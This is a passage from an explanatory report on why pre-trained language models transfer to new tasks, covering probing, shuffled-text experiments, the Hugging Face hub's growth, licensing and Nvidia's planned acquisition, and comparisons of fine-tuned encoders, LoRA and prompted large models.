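The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor. For MRPC, with about 3,700 examples, √(d/m) is 0.24 when d is 207. If d were BERT-Base's full 110 million, it would be 172, which is useless as a limit because an error rate can't exceed 1. The result holds only for models trained in the restricted way. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays within such a small space, though low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources, relies on a similar idea.

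Intrinsic dimension describes what pre-training achieves, but it does not show why predicting words should bring the weights close to good solutions for paraphrase detection. Measuring intrinsic dimension also requires fine-tuning on the task, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether a model will transfer.

### What probes find in ELMo and BERT

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's frozen vectors to predict a property such as a word's part of speech. If the probe succeeds, the vectors must contain information about that property. Researchers use probes to test whether language models learn grammar and meaning.

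Peters and colleagues tested ELMo's two LSTM layers in this way. A linear classifier identified parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy from the first layer and 96.8% from the second. For word senses, they averaged the vectors of all labelled examples of each sense and gave each new word the sense with the nearest average. The second layer had a higher F1 than the first, 69.0 against 67.4, while always choosing the first sense in the dictionary gave 65.9. CoVe's layers had lower scores but differed in the same directions. The differences between ELMo's layers are small, but they fit the idea that lower layers hold more information about grammar and upper layers more about meaning.

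BERT has more layers, which allows a finer comparison. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) froze the model and trained probes for eight tasks. Each probe received vectors only for the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through those vectors. They trained one probe on the input vectors alone, another with the first layer added, and so on, and recorded how much each new layer raised the score. They also trained a probe on a mix of all the layers, using ELMo's formula, and checked which layers got the most weight.

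Both measures gave roughly the same order. Information about parts of speech appeared first, then phrases, then grammatical links between words, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Older language systems typically carried out these steps in a similar order. But many examples needed little of this processing. The input vectors alone were enough to get about 89% of part-of-speech labels right.

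The order also varied between sentences. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes for lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. At higher layers, after a probe had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changed to an organisation (a sports team).

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for whole parse trees, which are diagrams linking each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", "chef" is one link from "was". The word "store" stands right next to "was" but is four links away. Hewitt and Manning searched for a single table of numbers B that would make distances between transformed vectors match distances in the tree:

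‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

They found such tables for ELMo and BERT but not for simpler vectors used as baselines. The same B has to work for every sentence, which limits how much of the parsing the probe can do itself. The recovered trees were approximate. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's blog post on the method, includes trees that wrongly attach "the" to a verb but keep subjects close to their verbs even when several other nouns come between them.

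### Control tasks

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may learn the task from them and rely little on any grammar in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels and trained the probe to predict it. These assignments have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

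For parts of speech, using ELMo's first layer, they found:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored 0.1 points higher on the real task but was much better at memorising. When the task was to link each word to the word it depends on, the larger probe scored 93.0% with random rules and 92.3% with real grammar.

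The check also weakens the conclusion about ELMo's layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because individual words are easier to identify from it, which helps a probe memorise their usual parts of speech.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, still presents selectivity as a standard baseline. But the measure has a weakness, according to *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Its method trains a prompt that makes the language model itself output the label, without a separate classifier. This probe reached 94.3% accuracy on parts of speech and 74.5% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests suggested the opposite. The random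 labels depend on word identity, which a model's vectors contain, so high accuracy on a control task can come partly from the vectors and not just from the probe.

Even a perfectly selective probe would not show whether grammar matters for transfer. Tenney and colleagues point out that finding a pattern in the vectors does not reveal how the network uses it. To test whether grammar matters, researchers have to remove it and measure the effect.

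### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

Sinha and colleagues did this by pre-training RoBERTa-Base on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence in random order. The model could still learn which words occur together, but it had lost most direct evidence of word order. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary, unshuffled task data. For comparison, they pre-trained another model on words drawn at random from the whole collection, which removed even the information about which words share a sentence. They got these accuracies:

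| Task | No pre-training | Random words | Shuffled sentences | Normal text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 65.7 | 71.9 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| QNLI | 62.2 | 66.9 | 89.1 | 92.5 |
| RTE | 53.0 | 53.7 | 68.5 | 73.6 |
| SST-2 | 82.0 | 83.2 | 90.4 | 93.8 |
| MRPC | 70.3 | 70.6 | 86.1 | 89.1 |
| PAWS | 56.6 | 58.6 | 89.7 | 94.5 |

Pre-training on shuffled text lowered scores by 3.3 points on average. On these six tasks, the shuffled model kept 72% to 89% of the gain from normal pre-training. The tasks include PAWS, a paraphrase test built from sentences that share many words but order them differently. Sinha and colleagues concluded that statistics about which words occur together largely explain why masked pre-training works.

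When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning data as well as the pre-training data, accuracy fell noticeably on most tasks, though only slightly on QQP and QNLI. So the tasks do depend on word order, but a model can often learn enough of it from the labelled examples during fine-tuning.

The experiment also gave new reasons to distrust probes. On one parsing test, a probe scored 80.4% with the normal model, 69.3% with the shuffled one and 74.2% with the model trained on random words, even though random words have no grammar to learn. Sinha and colleagues then tested the models without a probe, by having them fill in a masked verb. The normal model ranked the correct singular or plural form above the incorrect one 91.2% of the time and the shuffled model 59.0%, where chance is 50%. The shuffled model lacked grammatical knowledge that GLUE barely tests.

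In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the shuffling had left traces of the original order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together in the right order. Short sentences also kept some of their original word pairs by chance. A linear classifier trained on 10,000 examples used a model's vectors to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 72% of the time with the model trained on shuffled text, 80% with the model trained on normal text, and 50% with a model that had no position vectors.

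Ravishankar and colleagues also tried harder tasks. Shuffling lowered scores by an average of 1.75 points on two SuperGLUE tasks, but by 8.1 points on a group of more context-sensitive tasks. One of these uses sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the model has to work out who "he" is. The names alone don't help, and English marks the roles of Sid and Mark mainly through word order. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a large set of such problems, fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, where chance is 50%. These models had also been fine-tuned on normal sentences, so fine-tuning did not make up for the loss.

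Shuffling may also do so little damage on ordinary tasks because the words of a typical English sentence largely determine how they fit together. In *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021), a language model guessed the original order of shuffled test sentences. On most GLUE tasks, using the guessed order removed most or all of the drop in accuracy. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) reports only slight differences, in both directions, on word analogies for the shuffled models, and notes that the proposed explanations still lack wide confirmation.

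The experiments suggest that grammar plays a limited role. Most of the benefit on GLUE-style classification seems to come from learning which words occur together. This fits the word-prediction account, since the words of a film review, in any order, are often enough to guess whether "good" or "bad" belongs with them. Grammar learned in pre-training matters when the same words can be read in two ways.

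### When more pre-training does not help

The bound by Saunshi and colleagues improves whenever word prediction improves, but a fine-tuned model can still get worse, contrary to what developers often assume. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, after fine-tuning both on instructions. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion.

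Based on experiments and theory, they attribute this to the network's growing sensitivity to weight changes. As pre-training continues, a change of a given size, including one made by fine-tuning, does more damage to what the network already does well. This complicates the finding by Aghajanyan and colleagues that intrinsic dimension fell throughout pre-training. But their run used only about 100 billion tokens, so it could not have revealed a problem that appears after trillions.

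Pre-training may also fail to help chemical language models, which train on molecules written as text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which pre-training helped little on some tasks and worsened performance on others. It also notes that more pre-training data may not bring predictable gains when the downstream data is very different, as a small γ would suggest.

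Researchers have also studied transfer through pre-pretraining, a short stage before pre-training that uses data such as artificial languages. If a language made only of brackets helps, the benefit can't come from facts or word meanings. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) reports the best results from a language with several kinds of bracket, in which every bracket must close but different kinds may overlap, as in "( [ ) ]". One token of this language replaced more than one token of ordinary text, even for a model with a billion weights. A language of strings repeated twice made later learning worse. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which covers languages including Albanian, Czech and Finnish, reports that the extra stage doesn't always help.

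Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained a model on natural language, then reset its tokenizer, word vectors and output layer so that it could not carry over knowledge of particular words. It still learned much faster at first than a model with random weights, and the advantage was much larger than with the bracket language. They traced much of this advantage to an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. If "Jim Henson" appears early in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Henson" after the next "Jim".

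Fittschen and colleagues measured how much the circuit contributed after 30 million words of the main pre-training. Transplanting it alone into a random network recovered about 80% of the gain. Replacing it with random values in the pre-pretrained network removed almost all of the gain, and a hand-built circuit containing nothing specific to any language recovered all of it. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because they show that the network uses the mechanism. They are hard to reconcile with the harm from repeated strings in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, since repeated strings ought to be good practice for copying. The experiment also concerns transfer from one stage of language modelling to another, not to a labelled task.

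The gain can disappear with longer pre-training, presumably because a network that starts without the circuit eventually learns its own. Identifying the mechanism therefore helps predict how long a benefit will last. The word-prediction account can also predict failures before any fine-tuning, in cases where the labels don't affect the likely next words or the text is unfamiliar. It does not predict the harm from overtraining, but Springer and colleagues' work on sensitivity does. The grammar account correctly predicts that a model pre-trained on shuffled text will struggle with sentences like the one about Sid and Mark. Probe accuracy and intrinsic dimension have so far been more useful for describing successful transfer than for predicting when it will fail.

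## How downloading shared weights became the default, from platform data and interviews

Practitioners adopted pre-trained models before researchers could explain much about why the models transfer. Ruder's 2018 prediction that practitioners would soon download language models instead of word vectors proved roughly right. High benchmark scores were one reason, but developers also needed weights that were public, free to use and easy to load, and making them easy to load took the longest.

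### Four releases and one library

Anyone could download the weights and code for all four systems. The Allen Institute offered ELMo through AllenNLP early in 2018, fast.ai released ULMFiT's Wikipedia model in May, and OpenAI released GPT in June. Google published BERT's weights around the start of November, about three weeks after the paper, under a licence that allows commercial use. It released a multilingual version covering about 100 languages the same month.

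The four releases were incompatible. ELMo and ULMFiT each came with their own library for PyTorch, a software framework for neural networks, while GPT and BERT used another framework, TensorFlow. Each release had its own way of splitting text, storing weights and running training, so a developer who had built a classifier on GPT had to rewrite much of it to try BERT.

When BERT was released, Hugging Face, founded in 2016, was a small company with a chatbot app. Within weeks it published a PyTorch version of BERT, and it later added GPT and other models that users could run with the same set of commands. In September 2019 it renamed this library Transformers and made it work with both PyTorch and TensorFlow. The company's model hub began that year as a way to distribute the PyTorch versions of BERT and GPT-2, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025).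 Outside developers then began to upload their own models. By September 2026 the hub had more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Nvidia's chief executive in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026).

OpenAI soon moved away from open releases. In February 2019 it published only the smallest version of GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and it released the largest nine months later. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only as an online service, and it did not publish the weights of a large language model again until 2025. Google, Facebook and many universities kept publishing models like BERT.

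Hugging Face's download logs start in June 2020, after the switch from training models from scratch to downloading them, so the evidence for when the switch happened is indirect. Google announced in October 2019 that it was using BERT for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. In 2020 Anna Rogers and two colleagues reviewed some 150 studies of BERT and wrote that it had become a standard baseline for language experiments in little more than a year. This is good evidence about researchers and Google, but weaker evidence about ordinary software teams, who seldom publish what they do.

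### Loading, fine-tuning and publishing a model

A developer today usually starts by searching the hub. The site can filter models by task, language and licence and sort them by downloads or likes. Suppose the developer picks BERT-Base for the three-way inference task MNLI. This code loads it:

```
from transformers import AutoTokenizer, AutoModelForSequenceClassification

name = "google-bert/bert-base-uncased"
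tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(name, num_labels=3)
```

The library looks up the name on the hub and downloads the vocabulary, the weights and a short configuration file that lists the number of layers and the size of the vectors. The 110 million weights take up about 440 megabytes, at four bytes each. The library saves the files on disk for later runs. It then builds an empty network from the configuration and fills in the weights. The output layer for the three labels is new, so the library prints a warning that this layer still needs training.

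To fine-tune, the developer gives a ready-made training program the model, the labelled examples and a few settings, such as the learning rate. One more command uploads the result to the hub. The developer can add a model card, which describes the model and its uses, and tags for the licence, language and base model. Many people publish only an adapter, a small file of changes that users combine with the original weights.

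The same few lines of code work for thousands of other models if the developer changes the name. Unless the developer also specifies a version, the library loads the latest one, so the software continues to depend on whoever controls the "google-bert" account, who can change what it loads.

Many users skip fine-tuning because someone else has already done it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that the most downloaded model in its snapshot of the hub was a ready-made classifier that detects explicit images.

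### Family trees of models

Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models then on the hub and the text of every model card. They drew family trees using metadata tags that identify the model from which another was made. A child can be a fine-tuned model, an adapter, a merge of several parents' weights, or a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory.

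One family tree of models starts with a language model from IBM's Granite series and has 147 members. The base model has 18 children, five of them fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the 18 have children of their own, but the tree is five generations deep. A few trees on the hub are nearly 40 generations deep. A developer who downloads a model low in such a tree depends on choices that many people, mostly strangers, made earlier.

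Laufer and colleagues then compared licences across 320,065 links between parent and child models and found that they differed in 15% of cases. They could arrange the 20 most common licences in a single order, broadly from restrictive or commercial to permissive, and 84% of the changes followed it. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the same agreement, but it is most often replaced by the Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, which have no such condition. Some of these changes probably breach the original terms.

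Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern, since someone who fills in the licence field without checking is likely to pick a familiar permissive licence. Either way, a company that checks only the licence on the model it downloads can miss a restriction on an earlier model from which that one was derived.

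Large base models also tend to list many supported languages, while their descendants list one or a few, most often English. Over 75% of the models that name any language name English, and Chinese comes next with 4.4%. The metadata can't show how much ability a model has lost, because a developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English reviews may tag it "English".

Derived models also have shorter documentation, with a parent's model card on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models have cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". The Transformers training program can generate such a card with the settings and scores filled in, but the developer has to explain what the model is for.

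These changes have a common direction. Laufer and colleagues compared the words in the models' metadata and found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Random changes would have made the two models differ more from each other than from the parent.

The trees are incomplete because they include only the relationships that uploaders recorded. They also show different sizes of one model as unrelated. For example, the versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion weights count as the roots of separate families.

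### Whose models people download

Many models on the hub have hardly any users, so upload counts are a poor measure of use. Longpre and colleagues therefore studied downloads. Four of the nine researchers worked at Hugging Face, which gave the team access to weekly logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. This left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Paid annotators recorded details such as architecture and training data for 2,875 of the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads.

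The mix of models changed a great deal in those five years:

| Share of downloads, in percent | Up to 2022 | January–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2 | 37.0 |
| Models from individual users | 16.5 | 38.7 |
| Text encoders, such as BERT | 76.8 | 32.8 |
| Text decoders, such as GPT-2 | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| Quantized models | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| Models with disclosed and available training data | 79.3 | 39.8 |

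Text encoders lost more than half their share of downloads, much of it to image generators and other kinds of model that were rare on the hub in 2020. But they still had more downloads in 2025 than text decoders, the type behind today's chatbots. Most downloaded models are still small. The median size rose only from 326 million weights in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, slightly more than BERT-Large. The mean rose from 827 million to 20.8 billion over the same period because of a few very large models.

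Longpre and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to study markets. It adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

The index is the sum of the squares of developers' shares of downloads. Three developers with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and a monopoly gives 1. Before late 2022 the index was high, with Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounting for 40–60% of downloads. It fell steeply after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, when thousands of hobbyists began to publish their own variants. It began rising again in 2025, as the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen took 14% of the downloads of recent models. China accounted for 17.1% of these downloads, more than the United States at 15.8%.

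Some of the most popular accounts train no base models. Three groups that mainly convert other people's models into smaller or more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. One of them, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, more than DeepSeek. Whether this counts as a loss of influence for the original developers depends on who gets credit for a download. Longpre and colleagues credited the base model's developer in some charts and the uploader in others. A user who wants to know where a file came from needs to know both, because the uploader could have changed the weights.

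### What download counts miss

Raw download counts make BERT look even more popular. When Hugging Face announced ModernBERT in December 2024, it reported that BERT had more than 68 million downloads a month, the second-highest figure on the hub. The filtered logs of Longpre and colleagues average only about 36 million downloads a month for all 851,000 models combined. Traffic grew over the five years, so that average is too low for 2024, but much of the gap must come from how downloads were counted.

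Automated programs make many of the raw downloads. Developers often test software automatically on a fresh machine after every change, and a test that loads a model may download it again each time. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests load OPT-125M, a small Meta model that few people use. They found that outdated software of this kind inflates the counts for models from before 2023.

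Longpre and colleagues' rankings count a download only if the model was less than a year old. This removes much of the automatic traffic, but also real use of older models. If a hospital downloaded BERT in 2025 to fine-tune it, that download would not be counted. The true number of people who still choose BERT is between the raw and filtered figures, and neither measures how many of them fine-tune it.

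The logs don't record other kinds of use. A company can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and run it millions of times a day. People also get weights from other websites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. The logs cover only models that were public when the researchers collected the data, so they exclude private models and those already deleted. The logs are better suited to showing broad trends than to ranking individual models, and Longpre and colleagues recommend using them that way.

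### What practitioners check and what they find

Interviews can explain why people chose a model, which logs don't record. In 2023 Wenxin Jiang and colleagues published interviews with 12 practitioners who used Hugging Face. The practitioners reused models mainly because modern networks had become too complex and expensive to build from scratch. When choosing a model, they wanted to know who had trained it and on what data, whether they could reproduce its published results, and whether it would run on their hardware and software. They complained that this information was often missing, that models performed worse than described, and that downloaded models could carry security and other risks.

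Interviewing twelve people can reveal what kinds of problem exist but not how common they are, so Jiang and colleagues also measured the problems on the hub. In a later survey of 108 Hugging Face users, Jiang's group found a mismatch between how users wanted models to be named and the names uploaders chose. Names matter because, on a site with millions of models, a name may be all a user sees before deciding whether to look further.

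Model cards should fill many of these gaps. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of the models on the hub, with a median length of about 238 words. Models that belong to a family tree almost always have a card, though it may be only a few characters long. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards and found that developers usually filled in the section on training. They most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, and users need the last two to judge whether a model will work on a new task.

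Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and saw a moderate rise in weekly downloads, so some users seem to read the cards. Developers who upload a small derived model mainly for their own use may still see little reason to write one.

More and more developers keep their training data secret, so even a careful reader can't check it. This is a bigger loss than a short model card for someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on the test examples for a task or contains private text.

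Online discussions show what troubles users after they have chosen a model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, sorted 662 discussion threads from the hub by topic. The threads concerned 38 popular generative models, half of them about text models and half about models that also handle images or sound. These were the most frequent practical topics:

| Topic | Text models | Multimodal models |
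|---|---|---|
| Access and licences | 113 | 24 |
| Running and deploying the model | 46 | 75 |
| Documentation and tutorials | 29 | 43 |
| Training and fine-tuning | 31 | 36 |

Access was the largest problem for text models, especially Meta's Llama series, whose users must accept conditions and wait for approval before downloading the weights. Users raised fine-tuning less often, mostly with smaller models, and found it difficult even with methods that train only a small part of the network. Liu and colleagues also found complaints from users who could not reproduce published benchmark scores, a problem Jiang's interviewees had reported three years earlier.

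These forum threads show that larger models are less convenient to use than the early releases were, even when their weights are nominally open. They don't show that loading a classifier is still hard, because the sample contains no BERT-type models, which are smaller, need no permission and have had years of tutorials. Forums also overstate difficulties, because people rarely post when everything works.

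### Nvidia's plan to buy Hugging Face

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Hugging Face's website, a sign of how much the practice depends on that company. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

Huang promised to keep the hub open to models from every developer and to let users choose their own software, cloud provider and chips. "NVIDIA compute will not be required to build on or deploy through Hugging Face," he wrote. He also promised to improve the platform's safety, which is pressing because the platform attracts malicious uploads and because of a hacking incident earlier in 2026, mentioned in Semafor's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion*. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks the promises, lists four on openness. Nvidia included three of these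 in a filing with the US securities regulator, including continued support for other chipmakers. The filing does not include the fourth, Huang's pledge not to require Nvidia hardware.

Nvidia has commercial reasons to keep the hub open. Open models give customers an alternative to the closed laboratories and keep more of the market tied to Nvidia's hardware, as Fortune (2026) pointed out before the announcement. These reasons make a sudden closure unlikely, but they do less to rule out milder forms of favouritism. As the hub's owner, Nvidia could give higher rankings to models that run best on its chips, or make its cloud the default for paid hosting, without breaking a promise that users may choose something else.

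The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the hub to harm rivals, according to a Reuters report summarised by Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Lange (2026), writing for investors in *Nvidia's $12.9 Billion Hugging Face Bet Comes With One Huge Risk*, raised the concern that the developers who make the site valuable might leave.

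Anyone who has downloaded BERT could keep using it after leaving Hugging Face, and its licence allows other websites to host copies. Moving everything else would be harder, because many programs load models by their Hugging Face names, and the links between related models, the model cards and the discussions are all on the same site. A team that uses a few small classifiers could protect itself in an afternoon by saving the exact versions it needs, but the hub would be much harder to replace for a team that regularly tries new models.

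Huang, who had strongly supported open models, left his post at Nvidia on 12 November, while the deal was pending. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, responded by restating his commitment to open-source AI (Le Monde Informatique, *Hugging Face défend l'IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang*, 2026). Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and he returned to work on 1 December. As of 4 December, the purchase still needed regulatory approval, and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

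## Comparisons of fine-tuned models with prompted large models

In 2018, the main alternative to fine-tuning a classifier was training one from scratch. A developer can now describe the task to a large model in a sentence or two and get usable answers without any training. BERT's download counts don't show whether fine-tuning is still a good way to build a classifier given this newer option.

### Prompting and in-context learning

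OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) made prompting widely known. It was a left-to-right language model like the original GPT, but with 175 billion weights, roughly 1,600 times as many.

A prompt is the text that a user gives such a model to continue. To classify a film review, the user might write "Is this review positive or negative?", paste in the review and end with "Answer:". The program then compares the probabilities that the model assigns to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Saunshi and colleagues analysed this kind of comparison.

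Researchers call a prompt zero-shot if it contains only instructions, and few-shot if it also includes solved examples. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's weights. The examples affect the answer only because attention lets later tokens draw on earlier ones, an effect known as in-context learning. The model keeps nothing afterwards, so the program has to send the examples again with every request.

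Prompting removes the need for task training, but Hu, Shen and colleagues noted in *LoRA* (2021) that GPT-3's results depended heavily on how the user worded the prompt. Fine-tuning still improved its results significantly, though few people had the hardware to fine-tune a network of that size.

### Low-rank adaptation

Fully fine-tuning GPT-3 took 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory and produced a 350-gigabyte file for each task. Hu and colleagues, at Microsoft, reduced both figures by freezing the pre-trained weights and training a small correction to some of the network's tables of weights:

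W = W₀ + BA

W₀ is the frozen table. If it has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small. Suppose W₀ is 3 × 3 and r is 1. If B is the column (1, 0, 2) and A is the row (0.5, −1, 0), their product is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 |

Six trainable numbers have produced nine corrections, but every row has to be a multiple of A. The saving is much larger for a table of the size found in BERT-Base, 768 × 768, at rank 8:

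| | Calculation | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 768 × 768 | 589,824 |
| B | 768 × 8 | 6,144 |
| A | 8 × 768 | 6,144 |
| LoRA in total | 6,144 + 6,144 | 12,288 |

LoRA trains about 2% as many numbers. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the pre-trained model. After training, the developer can add BA to W₀ and save the result, which runs as fast as the original, or publish just A and B as a small adapter file.

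Hu and colleagues mostly applied LoRA to two attention weight matrices in each layer. For RoBERTa-Base, this meant 24 matrices and about 295,000 trainable parameters. With LoRA, the model averaged 87.2 on GLUE, compared with 86.4 for full fine-tuning of all 125 million parameters. The full fine-tuning scores came from earlier papers, so LoRA's small lead may reflect differences in set-up. On GPT-3, LoRA with 4.7 million trainable parameters scored 91.7% on MNLI, and full fine-tuning scored 89.5%. The file for each task shrank to about 35 megabytes, and training needed 350 gigabytes of memory.

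Hu and colleagues varied the rank on two tasks, and even rank 1 did nearly as well as higher ranks. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning needs few independent adjustments. Hu and colleagues did not expect such small ranks to work everywhere, for example on a task in a language missing from pre-training.

Other methods also train only a small part of the network. One inserts small new layers between the existing ones. These layers slowed GPT-2 Medium by 20–30% when it processed one short text at a time. Prefix tuning trains vectors for extra tokens at the start of the input, which leaves less room for the text itself. QLoRA, a later variant of LoRA, also quantizes the frozen weights.

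All these methods reduce the resources needed for training, but the full network still has to run for every request. A large model with a LoRA adapter therefore needs far more computation per text than BERT.

### Classification with plenty of labels

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compares fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The four datasets are IMDb, SST-2, AG News and DBPedia, which has encyclopedia entries of 14 types. The scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each category and averages the results over the categories.

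| | IMDb | SST-2 | AG News | DBPedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 25,000 | 47,144 | 120,000 | 560,000 |
| Best fine-tuned encoder | 94.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 99.4 |
| Best prompted model | 96.5 | 94.4 | 91.4 | 98.8 |
| Encoders, typical response in milliseconds | 235–622 | 98–147 | 108–197 | 133–206 |
| Prompted models, typical response in milliseconds | 345–1,315 | 326–1,394 | 332–1,435 | 406–1,128 |
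| Encoders, dollars per million requests | 12–33 | 5–8 | 6–10 | 7–11 |
| Prompted models, dollars per million requests | 843–2,120 | 192–600 | 276–1,272 | 463–2,702 |

Neither approach is always more accurate. The fine-tuned encoders have their clearest lead on AG News, probably because training on 120,000 labelled articles teaches a model the dataset's boundaries between categories such as business and technology news. Few-shot prompts did not close the gap, although they lengthened the average request to GPT-4o from 106 to 357 tokens.

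On SST-2, the encoders were only about 3 to 10 times faster, less than the one to two orders of magnitude claimed in the paper's abstract for both cost and speed. On the long IMDb reviews, GPT-4o was faster than the encoders, typically answering in 345 milliseconds, compared with 480 for BERT and 622 for RoBERTa. However, the encoders were running on two ordinary processor cores without a GPU.

Fine-tuned encoders have a large cost advantage over prompted large models, but it matters only at high volume. On AG News, 10,000 requests to GPT-4o would cost about $2.76, much less than paying someone to label a training set. The encoder figures also exclude the cost of labelling and training, and they hold only if the server stays busy.

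Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, tested newer commercial models on a harder task, which was to assign terrorist incidents to nine types of attack. The fine-tuned models had learned from about 170,000 labelled incidents, and the prompted models got one plain instruction with no examples. These are some of the results on 2,000 incidents:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
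| ConfliBERT, pre-trained on texts about conflict, fine-tuned | 79.7 | 0.708 |
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 75.8 | 0.580 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 65.9 | 0.602 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 61.0 | 0.526 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted | 56.5 | 0.492 |

Meher concludes that no prompted model matched any fine-tuned one, which is true of accuracy but not of macro F1, a measure that counts rare categories as much as common ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than ModernBERT on macro F1. Hijackings had only 613 training examples, and ModernBERT found 40 of the 154 in the full test set. Fine-tuning can thus be weak on rare categories even when the whole training set is very large. Meher expected better prompts to raise the commercial models' scores.

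Some comparisons use models that are now outdated. *Best of Both Worlds* (Mathur, Popuri and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 96% for RoBERTa and 83% for GPT-3.5 on survey answers from Walmart, where GPT-3.5 took six hours to process 10,000 records and RoBERTa took 12 minutes. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, so its accuracy and speed are poor guides to the current choice. GPT-4o, from 2024, is also well out of date. Meher's commercial models are more recent, but two of the three are their makers' cheaper, faster versions. None of these experiments shows how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. The finding that encoders are cheap to run is more likely to remain true, because a network with 100 million weights needs little computation.

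Fine-tuning is no longer limited to small encoders. *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026) tests models on identifying why one research paper cites another, and fine-tuned encoders beat the best prompted result on both datasets. The study also cites even higher scores for fine-tuned models with 7 and 14 billion weights. LoRA and similar methods have made fine-tuning models of this size affordable for many more developers.

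### How many labels fine-tuning needs

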